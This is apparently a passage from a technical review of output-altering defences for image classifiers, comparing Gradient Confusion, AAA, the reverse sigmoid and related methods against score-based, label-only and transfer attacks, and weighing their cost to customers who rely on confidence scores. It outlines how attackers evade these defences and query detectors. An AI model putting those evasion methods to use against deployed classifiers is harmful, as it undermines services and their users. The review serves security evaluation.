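| Bandits | 38.08% | 28.12% | 22.28% | 21.94% |
| Bandits, Euclidean | 3.33% | 0.94% | 8.17% | 3.35% |
| BruSLe | 66.78% | 38.59% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, GCD beat AAA against every attack, often by a wide margin. Random Logit Scaling beat GCD only against the standard version of Bandits, with an attack success rate of 25.11%. On the transformer, AAA did better than GCD against three of the five attacks. On ResNet-50, GCD did slightly better against SignHunter (20.17%, compared with 21.37% for Random Logit Scaling) and Bandits (35.65%, compared with 37.94% for AAA), but AAA did best against Square Attack. The paper's conclusion that GCD lowers success rates consistently across all configurations therefore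 holds only when GCD is compared with no defence.

Successful runs of Square Attack against GCD took an average of 11 queries on CIFAR-10, so most probably succeeded through the opening stripes and the first large squares. On ViT-B/16, they took an average of 257, compared with 92 against AAA. Some searches on ViT-B/16 were evidently still making progress after hundreds of queries, so a limit above 1,000 might let more succeed.

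### What the angles show

To explain the results, Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the one the attacker would follow. An angle of 0° means the attacker has the right direction, and an angle above 90° means that following the reported gradient would increase the true margin.

On ten CIFAR-10 images, over 100 steps of Square Attack, the average angle stayed between 25° and 28° with GCD but soon settled at 8° to 10° with AAA. On ten ImageNet images, the angles for GCD included values from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°, while those for AAA were mostly close to 0°. The researchers conclude that AAA reverses the slope only occasionally, while GCD misdirects the attacker throughout the search.

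But these angles are all below 90°, so following the gradient that GCD exposes usually still leads towards the boundary. At 50°, a small step along it lowers the true margin 64% as fast as a step in the best direction (cos 50° = 0.64), and at 26°, 90% as fast. GCD doesn't reverse the gradient, probably because the weight on the top class's logit stays positive and the weight on the runner-up's stays negative, whatever probabilities the solver outputs.

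For random search, Javeri and colleagues prove that a very small step in a random direction gives the attacker the wrong decision with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle. This is about 14% at 26° and 28% at 50°. These rates would slow the search, but they seem too low to explain why Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.38% to 30.71%. The solver's changing answers may add errors that the angles do not account for.

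The angles are even less useful for explaining AAA's effect. An average of 10° implies an error rate of about 6%, yet AAA reduced the success of the same attack to 43.41%. AAA traps a search near the bottom of a dip in the reported margin. Just before the bottom, the gradient points exactly the right way, but the attacker rejects any step that goes past the bottom and makes the reported margin rise again. The angle can therefore be small even when the search has stopped making progress.

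The theorems behind GCD are also weaker than the abstract's claim that the defence "provably slows" attacks that estimate gradients. The relevant theorem gives an upper limit on how large the true gradient can remain during the attack. GCD can raise that limit, but a higher limit doesn't force the attacker to take longer. Fu and colleagues make a similar objection to the theory behind random input noise. The theorem also describes a service that sometimes returns the true scores. GCD never deliberately returns them, which removes the term for the size of the true gradient from the inequality.

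The theorem about random search gives a lower limit on the attacker's errors, but for larger steps it subtracts a correction that grows with the step size and the number of values in the image. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the limit may well fall below zero for the changes that Square Attack makes, in which case it guarantees nothing.

### The adaptive attacks on Gradient Confusion

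Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. One averages ten outputs for each image, an approach based on expectation over transformation (EOT). The other is the Pendulum attack of Dashtbani and colleagues, which here reverses the search after ten failures. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
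| AAA, sine | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| GCD | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

GCD is the strongest of the three by this measure. But ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of images against GCD on the same network, more than either adaptive attack did. An attacker who knows about GCD can still choose the ordinary attack, so 33.83% is the fairer figure for its worst case. That is still the lowest of the three, but it cuts GCD's lead over random scaling from 6 percentage points to 2.4, a difference that chance alone could produce with 1,000 images.

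Averaging could not have helped against GCD or AAA, because a fixed rule always returns the same scores for the same input. An attacker who queries each candidate ten times wastes nine of those queries, so a limit of 1,000 queries allows only 100 candidates. This explains why averaging did worse than the ordinary attack against both defences.

The Pendulum attack was a reasonable test, but Dashtbani and colleagues designed it for AAA, where the reported margin often rises when the true margin falls, and vice versa. GCD changes the gradient's direction but usually doesn't reverse it, so an attacker gains little by searching in the opposite direction. Neither attack exploits anything specific to GCD.

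On ImageNet, GCD's solver changes 20 of the 1,000 probabilities, and the rescaling multiplies the other 980 by a common factor. The ratios between those 980 therefore stay exact, and an attack designed for GCD might use them to push the image towards one of those classes. The attacker could also run the published code for GCD on their own networks, where they know the true scores, and train a program to recover them, as D-DAE does in model stealing. No published work has tested either idea, and both might fail.

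### How the two designs compare

| | Dashed Line Defense | Gradient Confusion Defense |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs from the model | Scores | Scores and gradients |
| Limit on distortion | Margin changes by at most 6 logits | Intended limit of 0.5 on the total change in probabilities |
| Added time per query | Negligible, according to its inventors | About 15%, according to its inventors |
| Query budget in tests | 2,500, or 1,500 with a Euclidean limit | 1,000 |
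| Attacks tested | Square Attack | Square Attack, SignHunter, Bandits, BruSLe |
| Adaptive tactics tested | Switching, exploring, simulated annealing | Switching (Pendulum), averaging |

GCD needs gradients, which limits who can use it. A company that resells another firm's classifier sees only the scores, so it could add Dashed Line Defense but not GCD. GCD's output also depends on more than the scores, since two images with identical scores can get different answers if their gradients differ.

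GCD may also be slower than Javeri and colleagues suggest. They give the 15% figure without showing any measurements. Computing a gradient usually takes at least about as long as running the network once, and GCD must also run its solver.

The published results do not show which design protects better. The 60.9% for Dashed Line Defense is accuracy on WideResNet-50 after 2,500 queries, while the 33.83% for GCD is the attack's success rate on ViT-B/16 after 1,000 queries. Javeri and colleagues did not test Dashed Line Defense. They list five rival defences but report results for only four, omitting one that adds noise inside the network. One of them also co-wrote the paper on random scaling, so that comparison was not independent.

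Fu and colleagues justify using only Square Attack by saying that BlackboxBench identifies it as the strongest score-based attack available. BlackboxBench ranks hybrid attacks higher, but neither team tried a hybrid such as QueryNet on its own defence. Both teams also tested only untargeted attacks.

A few searches of arXiv and the wider web found no published break of either defence and no replication by another group. Both designs are recent, so the lack of a published break is only weak evidence that they are strong.

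## Can an attacker ignore the scores altogether?

Most output defences leave the labels correct, and correct labels are enough to find adversarial examples. An attacker who distrusts the scores can search along the decision boundary, rebuild a score by counting labels on noisy copies of an image, or compute the adversarial example on a different model.

Designers of output defences reply that label-only attacks need thousands of queries where score-based attacks need dozens. The measurements below support this argument for small changes to an image, but it is much weaker for larger ones. In a test by Chen and colleagues, a label-only attack with 2,500 queries left 10.38% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified. Transfer attacks can avoid almost all of these queries.

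### Walking along the boundary

A score-based attack starts from the original image and looks for a wrong label. A label-only attack usually starts instead with a large change that already produces a wrong label, then shrinks the change while the label stays wrong, as *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes. The attack succeeds once the change fits within the limit. The label typically changes only near the decision boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out, so the search has to stay close to it.

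Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's Boundary Attack is the simplest attack that ignores the scores. To attack a picture of a cat, the attacker might start from a photograph of a fox. Each step moves the current image a short way in a random direction that keeps its distance from the cat the same, then moves it slightly towards the cat. If the model still gives a wrong label, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise they go back and try another direction.

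Suppose the fox image starts at a Euclidean distance of 10 from the cat image, and each successful step removes 1% of the remaining distance. Reaching a distance of 1 takes about 229 successful steps, or roughly 900 queries if one step in four succeeds. Real attacks tend to need many more queries because the steps must shrink as the image approaches the nearest part of the boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes the Boundary Attack's very poor efficiency to its blind search.

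HopSkipJump, published by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2020, uses labels to choose a better direction. The attacker first finds an image x on the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a correctly labelled image and a wrongly labelled one. Ten queries narrow a gap of 8 to less than 0.01. The attacker then tries B small random changes u_1 to u_B and computes

n = (1/B) Σ_b φ_b u_b,

where φ_b is +1 if x + δu_b gets a wrong label and −1 if it is still a cat. The small number δ sets the size of the changes. The average n points roughly at right angles to the boundary, away from the cat side. The attacker moves in that direction, goes back towards the original until the label is about to change, and repeats the process.

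On the boundary, labels are almost as useful as scores for finding a direction. From each random change, the attacker learns only a sign, whereas exact scores would give a slope. But if the boundary is nearly flat and the directions are Gaussian, estimating a direction from signs takes only about 1.6 (π/2) times as many queries as estimating it equally well from exact slopes. This figure comes from a standard calculation, not a measurement in these papers. Many of the extra queries in a label-only attack come from starting far away and having to return to the boundary after every move.

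### Measuring distance with labels

Ray search gives the attacker a continuous quantity to minimise, even though the service returns only labels. For a direction v of length 1, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* defines it as

g(v) = min{ r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y }.

Here x is the original image, y is its label and F is the label the model returns. The value g(v) is the distance from the original to the boundary in direction v, and the attacker wants the direction with the smallest distance.

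Finding g(v) takes a series of queries, but rejecting a poor direction takes only one. Suppose the best direction so far reaches the boundary at a distance of 4.0. To test a new direction v′, the attacker queries x + 4.0·v′. If the answer is "fox", the boundary is closer than 4.0 in the new direction, and the attacker makes a few more queries to find out how close. If the answer is "cat", the attacker normally discards v′. RayS, a label-only attack from 2020, uses this shortcut. A random search with scores also takes one query to reject a candidate, but here no rewriting of the scores can distort the comparison.

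Zheng and colleagues compared 13 label-only attacks. CISA, which adapts its sampling and step size, performed best overall and shrank the change to the input fastest in the early queries. RayS and SFA, another random-search attack, also found small changes with few queries. The oldest attacks, including the Boundary Attack, had low success rates and needed many queries. Success rates improved markedly after 2020.

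Newer work continues both approaches. TtBA improves on HopSkipJump by combining the current direction with an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and by using the boundary's curvature to detect when the search is stuck. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds information from substitute models to a ray search. *GuidedRay* (2026) searches for a diverse set of directions in targeted attacks, where the attacker has to make the model predict one particular class.

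To obstruct these searches, a defender has to return some wrong labels. Near the boundary, a single wrong label can send the halving procedure into the wrong half of the gap. Aithal and Li's noise on uncertain answers has this effect, as does random noise on the input. But Zheng and colleagues found that input noise mainly made attacks slower. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries and a limit of ε = 0.03, RayS and SFA still succeeded on more than 70% of images against both input noise and adversarially trained models. Three attacks based on HopSkipJump succeeded on about 40%, and the first ray-search attack often failed on every image.

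### Counting labels on noisy copies

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a more direct substitute for the missing score. The attacker adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts the labels. If the model still labels 80 out of 100 noisy copies "cat", the attacker treats 80% as the score for cat and can use it in an ordinary score-based search.

The count is only an estimate. If the true share is p and the attacker uses n copies, its standard error is

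√( p(1 − p)/n ).

With p = 0.80 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.04, so a count of 80 means the true share is probably between 72% and 88%. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. In the table's example, the current image has a true share of 80%, and the attacker compares it with a candidate closer to the boundary.

| Candidate's true share | Chance of choosing the wrong image, 100 copies each | Copies of each image needed to be right 95% of the time |
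|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 100 |
| 75% | 20% | about 380 |
| 77% | 30% | about 1,000 |

The amount of noise also matters. If the boundary is flat and is three standard deviations of the noise away, 99.87% of noisy copies keep the original label. The model would label all 100 copies "cat" about 87% of the time, and the attacker would learn almost nothing. Much heavier noise would reach the boundary but could make the picture unrecognisable. Ilyas and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from an image of the class they want the model to return and moving gradually towards the original.

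The label-only attack in "Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" needed millions of queries per image. That would have cost about $6,500 at Clarifai's price at the time, compared with $28 for an attack that could see all the probabilities. Ray search needs fewer queries, partly because it can reject a candidate after one query instead of 100.

### Labels and scores at the same limit

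A fair comparison gives score-based and label-only attacks the same images, query budget and limit on the change. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 queries per image, using Square Attack, which relies on scores, and RamBo, a label-only attack published in 2022. The figures are accuracy under attack, and the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change.

| Limit | Labels only (RamBo), no defence | Scores (Square Attack), no defence | Scores (Square Attack), AAA linear |
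|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78% | 18.75% | 92.63% |
| 1.0 | 94.74% | 2.22% | 90.01% |
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 0.31% | 82.38% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 0.02% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 0.01% | 63.46% |

At limits of up to 1.5, Square Attack fooled the undefended model far more often than RamBo did. At 1.5, Square Attack succeeded on nearly every image and RamBo on almost none. This is the evidence for the claim that attackers without usable scores pose little threat.

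The last two rows, however, suggest that an attacker facing AAA would do better to ignore the scores. AAA hardly ever changes a label, so RamBo should do about as well against a model with AAA as against one without. At a limit of 2.5, using only labels would therefore leave the model with about 10% accuracy instead of 63%. At 2.0, the attacker would still do slightly better with labels.

A limit of 2.5 is larger than usual but not absurd. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 11.5/255. The common limit of ε = 8/255 allows a length of up to 1.74.

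RamBo probably improves suddenly between 2.0 and 2.5 because of when its queries ran out. A label-only attack keeps shrinking the change until its budget ends, and on 59% of the images the change had apparently shrunk to a length between 2.0 and 2.5 by then. More queries would probably have brought many of those below 2.0. The table therefore shows how far one attack got in 2,500 queries, not that a smaller limit on the change is safe.

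AAA looked far better than adversarial training under Square Attack at a limit of 2.5, but that advantage disappears if AAA's accuracy under a label-only attack is about 10%. Chen and colleagues did not run RamBo against the adversarially trained model, so we can't tell from the table which defence would do better against an attacker who could choose either attack.

Zheng and colleagues also tested score-based and label-only attacks under the same conditions on ImageNet, with ε = 0.03 and up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks. Almost all the score-based attacks reached high success rates. Label-only results varied more, and for some images the label-only attacks needed nearly all the allowed queries or all failed. These images tended to be far from the decision boundary, so score-based attacks also needed many queries on them.

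### Attacking a different model

An attacker with a good substitute model can compute adversarial examples without contacting the service. *Hard-Label Based Small Query Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) credits Papernot and colleagues with introducing the first applicable black-box attack in 2016. They began with a small set of suitable images, used the target to label them, and trained a substitute on the results. To help the substitute learn the target's decision boundary, they then changed each image in a direction that strongly affected the substitute's output, labelled the new images with the target, and trained again. Once the substitute was good enough, they computed adversarial examples from its gradients and submitted them to the target.

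Labels are enough for this training, so a label-preserving defence can't prevent it. The attacker also needs to train the copy only once. In model-stealing tests by Lee and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 copy trained on 19,200 labels agreed with the original on 78% of images. If an attacker used that copy to attack 10,000 images, training it would have taken about two queries per image attacked. However, agreement on ordinary images doesn't measure how many adversarial examples would transfer.

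If a public model performs the same task, the attacker may not even need this training. The table gives transfer success rates from BlackboxBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for adversarial examples computed on a ResNet-50, and shows how much the attack method matters. The basic attack repeats small gradient steps on that one network, while the Bayesian attack derives many slightly different networks from it, so its examples depend less on the peculiarities of the original.

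| Target model | Basic attack | Bayesian attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 37.9% | 98.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 29.9% | 98.0% |
| VGG-19 | 14.2% | 87.6% |
| PyramidNet-272 | 4.9% | 64.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 4.2% | 5.1% |

These rates come from a single test setting, so they can be compared with one another but not with those of the query attacks above. The better attack fooled most of the ordinary models without using their scores or labels during the search, so an output defence would not protect a service running one of those models.

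The adversarially trained model resisted both attacks in this setting, but in another of the leaderboard's settings, examples from a VGG-19 substitute fooled it about a third of the time. The choice of substitute may also make the model look safer than it is. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer best between models with the same type of training, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was a poor choice against this target. An attacker could download an adversarially trained substitute instead.

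Similar architecture is a less reliable guide to whether adversarial examples will transfer between networks. Zheng and colleagues found substantial transfer within every family of networks they tested, but also between ConvNeXt and Swin, which process images quite differently. So an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture may still choose a suitable substitute.

Benchmark results can nevertheless overstate how well transfer attacks work. *TransferBench* tested attacks that combine several substitutes in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including robust targets. It found that existing methods did not generalise to the harder settings, and that refining the examples with queries to the target brought little or no benefit. If so, an output defence that disrupts this refinement would do little to reduce these attackers' success.

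A transfer attacker can also make several attempts. If each of five finished examples had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 83%, and trying them all would take five queries. Real attempts aren't independent, because an image that is hard to attack using one substitute is often hard to attack using another. But even a modest success rate may be enough for an attacker who can choose among many images.

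### When the extra queries matter

The reply about thousands and dozens of queries assumes that the attacker has no good substitute model. That assumption may be reasonable for a classifier trained on private medical scans, but it is much less reasonable for one that labels everyday photographs.

If transfer fails, whether an attacker can afford to ignore the scores depends mostly on the number of images. At $2.40 per thousand queries, a label-only attack that takes 5,000 queries costs $12 per image. Attacking 10,000 images would cost $120,000, compared with $2,400 for a score-based attack that takes 100 queries per image. An output defence can therefore make bulk attacks much less attractive, provided that attackers can't undo the changes to the scores.

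The gap may also shrink, because Chen and colleagues used a single label-only attack from 2022 and faster ones have appeared since. The calculation about signs and slopes suggests that labels contain enough information to improve these attacks further.

Attackers can also combine methods by running Square Attack for its first hundred queries, when large changes sometimes alter the label without much guidance from the scores, and then switching to a label-only search for the images whose labels have not changed. The defence then increases the number of queries needed only for these harder images.

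### Detecting the search

A long search sends hundreds or thousands of slightly altered versions of the same picture, which few honest users would do. A service can look for this pattern and block the account, so an output defence that forces an attacker to send more queries could help stop the attack.

An early detector by Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner converts each image into a short list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar images similar lists. It compares each new query with the most similar earlier queries from the same account and reports an attack if their average distance from the new query is too small. Other designs store compact fingerprints of the images, which makes comparison faster.

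Suppose a service blocks an account after 50 near-identical queries. Many score-based attacks on an undefended model would finish before the block, since Square Attack needed an average of 31 queries on VGG-16. A label-only attack that needs 5,000 queries would use up about 100 accounts. If opening an account requires a payment card or a phone number, the accounts could cost far more than the queries.

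Chen and colleagues' results after 100 queries give a rough idea of what AAA could add to a detector that always stopped an attack at that point. By then, ordinary Square Attack had more than halved the accuracy of the undefended CIFAR-10 model, while the model protected by the sine version of AAA still classified about three quarters of images correctly, even under the adaptive attacks. A label-only search would barely have started. The two defences could therefore work well together, because the detector limits the number of queries and AAA makes the early ones less useful.

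Such a detector has to recognise the queries as related, and attackers can make that difficult. They can divide the search among many accounts, which works unless the service compares queries across all its users. They can rotate, crop or brighten each image before sending it, as long as the label stays the same. They can also take larger steps, so successive queries look less alike. This makes the estimated directions less accurate and therefore requires more queries, but it can defeat a detector with a fixed similarity threshold.

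In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues tested attacks that adapt in this way. Their attacker sends queries to learn how different two images must be to avoid detection, then adjusts the search so that its queries differ by slightly more than that. They applied the method to six existing attacks, including label-only ones. Against recent detectors, success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. A detector that works against standard attack software may therefore fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

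Fu and colleagues treat detection as a largely separate subject, but they note that it forces attackers to use fewer queries. A stricter threshold would force them to use fewer still, but it would also flag more honest users who upload video frames or several photos of the same scene.

Transfer attacks leave much less evidence for a detector. An attacker who makes the adversarial image on a public model may send the service only that image. An attacker who trains a substitute model on the service's labels can send thousands of unrelated photographs, which look like any large customer's queries.

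## What do altered scores cost honest users, and where are they used?

A service that returns misleading scores to attackers also returns them to its customers, because it usually can't tell the two apart. Lee and colleagues accept that the reverse sigmoid distorts confident predictions most, but they expect this to affect few decisions, since the top class rarely changes. That is reasonable for customers who read only the label, but many also use the score.

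### How people use confidence scores

The simplest use of a confidence score is to compare it with a threshold. A factory might send photographs of its parts to a classifier that labels them "sound" or "faulty", accept the label when the confidence is at least 0.9, and refer the rest to a human inspector. Hospitals can divide work between a model and their staff in the same way. *Input threats*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, names medical decision support as a case where users may need confidence scores.

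Other systems combine several models. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a commercial detector of phishing websites in which several image classifiers each look for a different warning sign, such as a copied logo or a login form. The detector blocks or allows the site based on their combined score.

### A threshold that stops working

Suppose the factory's supplier adds the reverse sigmoid with the default settings used earlier (β = 1 and γ = 0.1). The factory still refers every part with a reported confidence below 0.9.

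| Confidence before the defence | Reported confidence | Threshold 0.9, no defence | Threshold 0.9, with defence | Threshold 0.75, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.5% | Refer | Refer | Accept |
| 95% | 87.7% | Accept | Refer | Accept |
| 99.9% | 83.3% | Accept | Refer | Accept |
| 99.9999% | 70.1% | Accept | Refer | Refer |

With two classes and these settings, the reported confidence never rises above about 88.4%, so the inspectors have to check every part. If the factory lowers the threshold to 0.75, it accepts a part with an original confidence of 80% but refers one at 99.9999% to the inspectors. No threshold can fix this, because the formula gives some very confident predictions lower scores than doubtful ones.

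The linear version of Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which reverses the margin within bands, can cause errors in both directions. With two classes, the margin alone determines the confidence, so the defence cannot change the margin and keep the confidence accurate. At the published settings, a prediction at 98.9% comes back as 81.8% and vice versa, so the factory would refer a part the model scored at 98.9% and accept one it scored at 81.8%. These figures are calculated from the formula. Chen and colleagues tested AAA on models with ten and 1,000 classes, where it has more freedom to correct the confidence.

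Random scaling usually overstates confidence, because with factors between 0.5 and 10, about 95% of queries get a factor above 1. The cat image from the first section has a true confidence of 78.6%, but this defence would report more than 90% on about 89% of queries. A customer who submitted the same photograph twice could get two different decisions.

Distorted scores can also change the final label when a customer combines models, even though each model's own label stays the same. Suppose a factory averages the scores of two models, and one gives a part a 99.9% chance of being sound while the other gives it 10%. The average is 55%, so the factory accepts the part. If the first model's supplier adds the reverse sigmoid, that model's score drops to 83.3%, the average falls to 47%, and the combined label becomes "faulty".

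### Calibration

The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, a tester sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 90 right, then makes 100 at 70% and gets 75 right. Both groups are off by 5 percentage points, so the ECE is ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5%. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the two errors don't cancel.

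Chen and colleagues measured the ECE of three ordinarily trained networks, with and without defences, and of adversarially trained networks for the same tasks.

| Network | No defence | Adversarial training | Random input noise | AAA, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 3.52% | 11.00% | 6.32% | 2.46% |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 5.42% | 5.03% | 5.79% | 4.30% |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | 8.37% | 5.74% | 8.93% | 7.38% |

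AAA lowered the error on all three networks, while input noise raised it. Adversarial training had by far the highest error on CIFAR-10 but the lowest on ResNeXt-101.

The improvement probably comes from AAA's correction for overconfidence (temperature scaling), not from the misleading margins. Any service could apply temperature scaling without AAA, but the undefended networks in the table don't have it. Chen and colleagues also found that settings which strengthen the defence, such as wider bands, tend to raise the ECE. This suggests that the misleading margins worsen calibration, but that temperature scaling more than offsets the effect at the published settings.

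A low ECE also doesn't guarantee useful scores. The model in the example got 165 of its 200 predictions right. If it reported 82.5% confidence for every prediction, its ECE would be zero, but the factory couldn't use the scores to decide which parts to inspect.

In a ten-class model, a margin above 6 gives the top class a probability of at least 97.8%. With bands 6 wide, AAA aims to keep such margins above 6, so the confidence barely changes. AAA can change confidence by a large amount only when the margin is below 6, and these cases include the doubtful predictions that a referral threshold should catch. If most images have larger margins, the ECE gives these doubtful predictions little weight.

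Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that the damage is limited. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by the probability that the undefended model gave to the correct class, divided them into 100 groups, and plotted each group's average confidence. AAA changed these averages less than input noise or adversarial training did. But customers apply a threshold to each image, not to group averages, so a more direct test would count how many wrong predictions pass the threshold before and after the defence is added.

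### How far the scores move

Javeri and colleagues compared the original and returned scores for 1,000 ImageNet images. They measured the difference with the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute change in each class's probability and can be at most 2.

| Defence | Average ℓ1 distance | Largest ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random input noise | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| Noise on the logits | 0.26 | 1.77 |
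| AAA, sine | 0.28 | 1.60 |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| Gradient Confusion | 0.58 | 1.25 |

Probability that leaves one class goes to another, so the ℓ1 distance is twice the amount moved. Gradient Confusion's average distance of 0.58 means it moves an average of 29 percentage points of probability per image, compared with 14 for AAA. Gradient Confusion changed every image's scores by at least 0.07, while each of the other defences left the scores of at least one image almost unchanged.

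A larger distance doesn't always mean worse scores for the user. If the original scores are overconfident, changing them can make them more accurate, as temperature scaling does. Input noise has the smallest average distance in the table, yet it raised the ECE in all three of Chen and colleagues' tests. Javeri and colleagues evaluated Gradient Confusion by attack success, number of queries and clean accuracy, so its effect on calibration remains unknown.

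For the reverse sigmoid, Lee and colleagues report a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If y_j is the original probability of class j and ŷ_j is the returned one, the usual reading of their notation gives

KL = Σ_j ŷ_j ln(ŷ_j / y_j).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is 0 for identical scores and grows quickly when the defence gives substantial probability to a class to which the model had given almost no probability. In the factory example, reporting 83.3% instead of 99.9% gives a value of about 0.70 nats.

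The averages were 1.26 nats on CIFAR-10 and 3.27 on MNIST, where the defence changed so few labels that a customer who checked only the labels would hardly notice it. Lee and colleagues also give an average change of 0.48 per class for CIFAR-10, but this must be a mistake or a different kind of average, because over ten classes it would add up to 4.8, and the total cannot exceed 2.

### Returning less instead

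A service can also return accurate scores in less detail. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes three simple postprocessors that do this, as well as one that adds Gaussian noise and one that applies the reverse sigmoid. The table shows what each postprocessor, at its default settings, would do to the scores for the cat image.

| Postprocessor | Returned for the cat image | Can a customer apply a 0.9 threshold? |
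|---|---|---|
| Rounded (three decimals) | Cat 0.786, fox 0.175, dog 0.039 | Yes, with an error of at most 0.0005 |
| HighConfidence (scores of at least 0.25) | Cat 0.786 | Yes |
| ClassLabels | Cat | No |
| GaussianNoise (standard deviation 0.2) | Different scores on each query | Not reliably |
| ReverseSigmoid | Cat 0.694, fox 0.197, dog 0.109 | Not reliably |

Rounding does little harm to customers because they know the largest possible error. It may not hinder attackers much either. If the service rounds to one decimal, the original image gets 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for fox, while candidate A from the first section, a changed image with a smaller true logit margin, gets 0.7 and 0.2. The attacker still sees the margin fall and keeps the change. Rounding hinders attackers more when the model is very confident. A model that is 99.9% sure returns 1.0 for the top class until its confidence drops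 below 95%, so an attacker who takes small steps gets no guidance at first.

Returning coarse ranges instead of exact scores can leave the customer's decision unchanged. If the factory only needs to know whether the confidence is at least 0.9, the service can return "accept" or "refer" with the label. An attacker can use the switch from "accept" to "refer" as an extra boundary on the way to a wrong label, but learns little between that boundary and the one where the label changes.

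Removing scores altogether hinders attackers the most, although newer label-only attacks have reduced this advantage. It is also the worst option for customers, and Chen and colleagues argue that real services need to show when a prediction may be wrong.

Customers who get only a label know that they have no measure of confidence, but those who get an altered score may set a threshold, test it on a few easy cases and trust it. A service that alters its scores could warn customers not to use them as probabilities, but attackers would also learn from the warning that a defence is present. The service could instead give accurate scores to customers whose identity it has checked, though an attacker might gain access to one of their accounts.

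### What professional guidance recommends

Guidance for companies mostly recommends returning less information. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has an entry called "Passive AI Output Obfuscation", and PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces parts of the catalogue, lists four approaches under it:

- Show fewer results.
- Use less specific classes.
- Reduce the precision of numerical outputs.
- Use randomised smoothing.

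The first three give the customer less detail, and the fourth takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. None of them returns deliberately misleading scores. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* adds that class scores can leak through logs and API responses even when the system doesn't need them and the designers never meant users to see them. Honest users lose nothing when such scores are removed.

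Being listed in such a catalogue isn't evidence that a method works. *MITRE ATLAS course of action*, a copy of the ATLAS mitigations that Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre (CIRCL) keeps, lists "network distillation" as a way to make models robust. That may mean defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016.

OWASP's more detailed advice, under the heading "Obscure confidence", is to round scores, replace them with coarse ranges or remove them, and then check that the system still does its job. Where users need confidence scores, as in medical or safety-critical work, it says services should still reveal as little as necessary, for example by rounding or adding noise.

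Noise seems a poor choice for those uses. If a service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the toolbox's default, a score of 0.95 falls below a threshold of 0.9 on about 40% of queries. Rounding to two decimals would leave the score at 0.95.

OWASP acknowledges that attackers can still estimate hidden confidence scores by submitting slightly different inputs and watching for changes in the output. It also warns that hiding confidence can resemble gradient masking, "which is known to be a fragile defense if used alone", and tells companies to measure the reduction in risk instead of assuming it.

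Elsewhere in the guide, OWASP lists adding noise to the output as a possible response to a suspected attack. A service that added noise only for suspicious accounts would spare most honest users, but any customer its detector wrongly flagged would get unreliable scores without knowing why.

HITRUST, whose security certification is common in American health care, makes similar advice a requirement. It calls for less precise and less specific outputs, for example by omitting or rounding the confidence score. This could hinder medical staff who use the scores to decide which cases to review.

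AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a broader purpose. It classifies attacks on AI systems, defines the terms, and describes ways to reduce the harm, to inform later standards and practice guides.

### Are output defences in use?

Some services limit their scores, as the two Google image classifiers described in the first section did in 2018. Google may have done this for simplicity rather than security.

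There is no comparable evidence that services use misleading scores. The papers that introduced the reverse sigmoid, AAA and Gradient Confusion report experiments on research datasets and name no commercial service that uses the defence. The entries from MITRE, OWASP and HITRUST don't name one either. A software library includes the reverse sigmoid, which makes it easy to try but doesn't show that anyone relies on it. A company that used such a defence would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody does.

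The attack that MITRE records against the phishing detector shows why some companies may see little need for a defence that alters scores. In 2022, researchers found adversarial examples in the detector's logs. The attackers appeared to have altered brand logos by hand, using simple tricks. Their websites got past the classifier that looks for copied branding, but other parts of the detector caught them. Nothing in MITRE's account suggests that the attackers used the classifier's scores, and if they didn't, changing the scores would not have stopped them.
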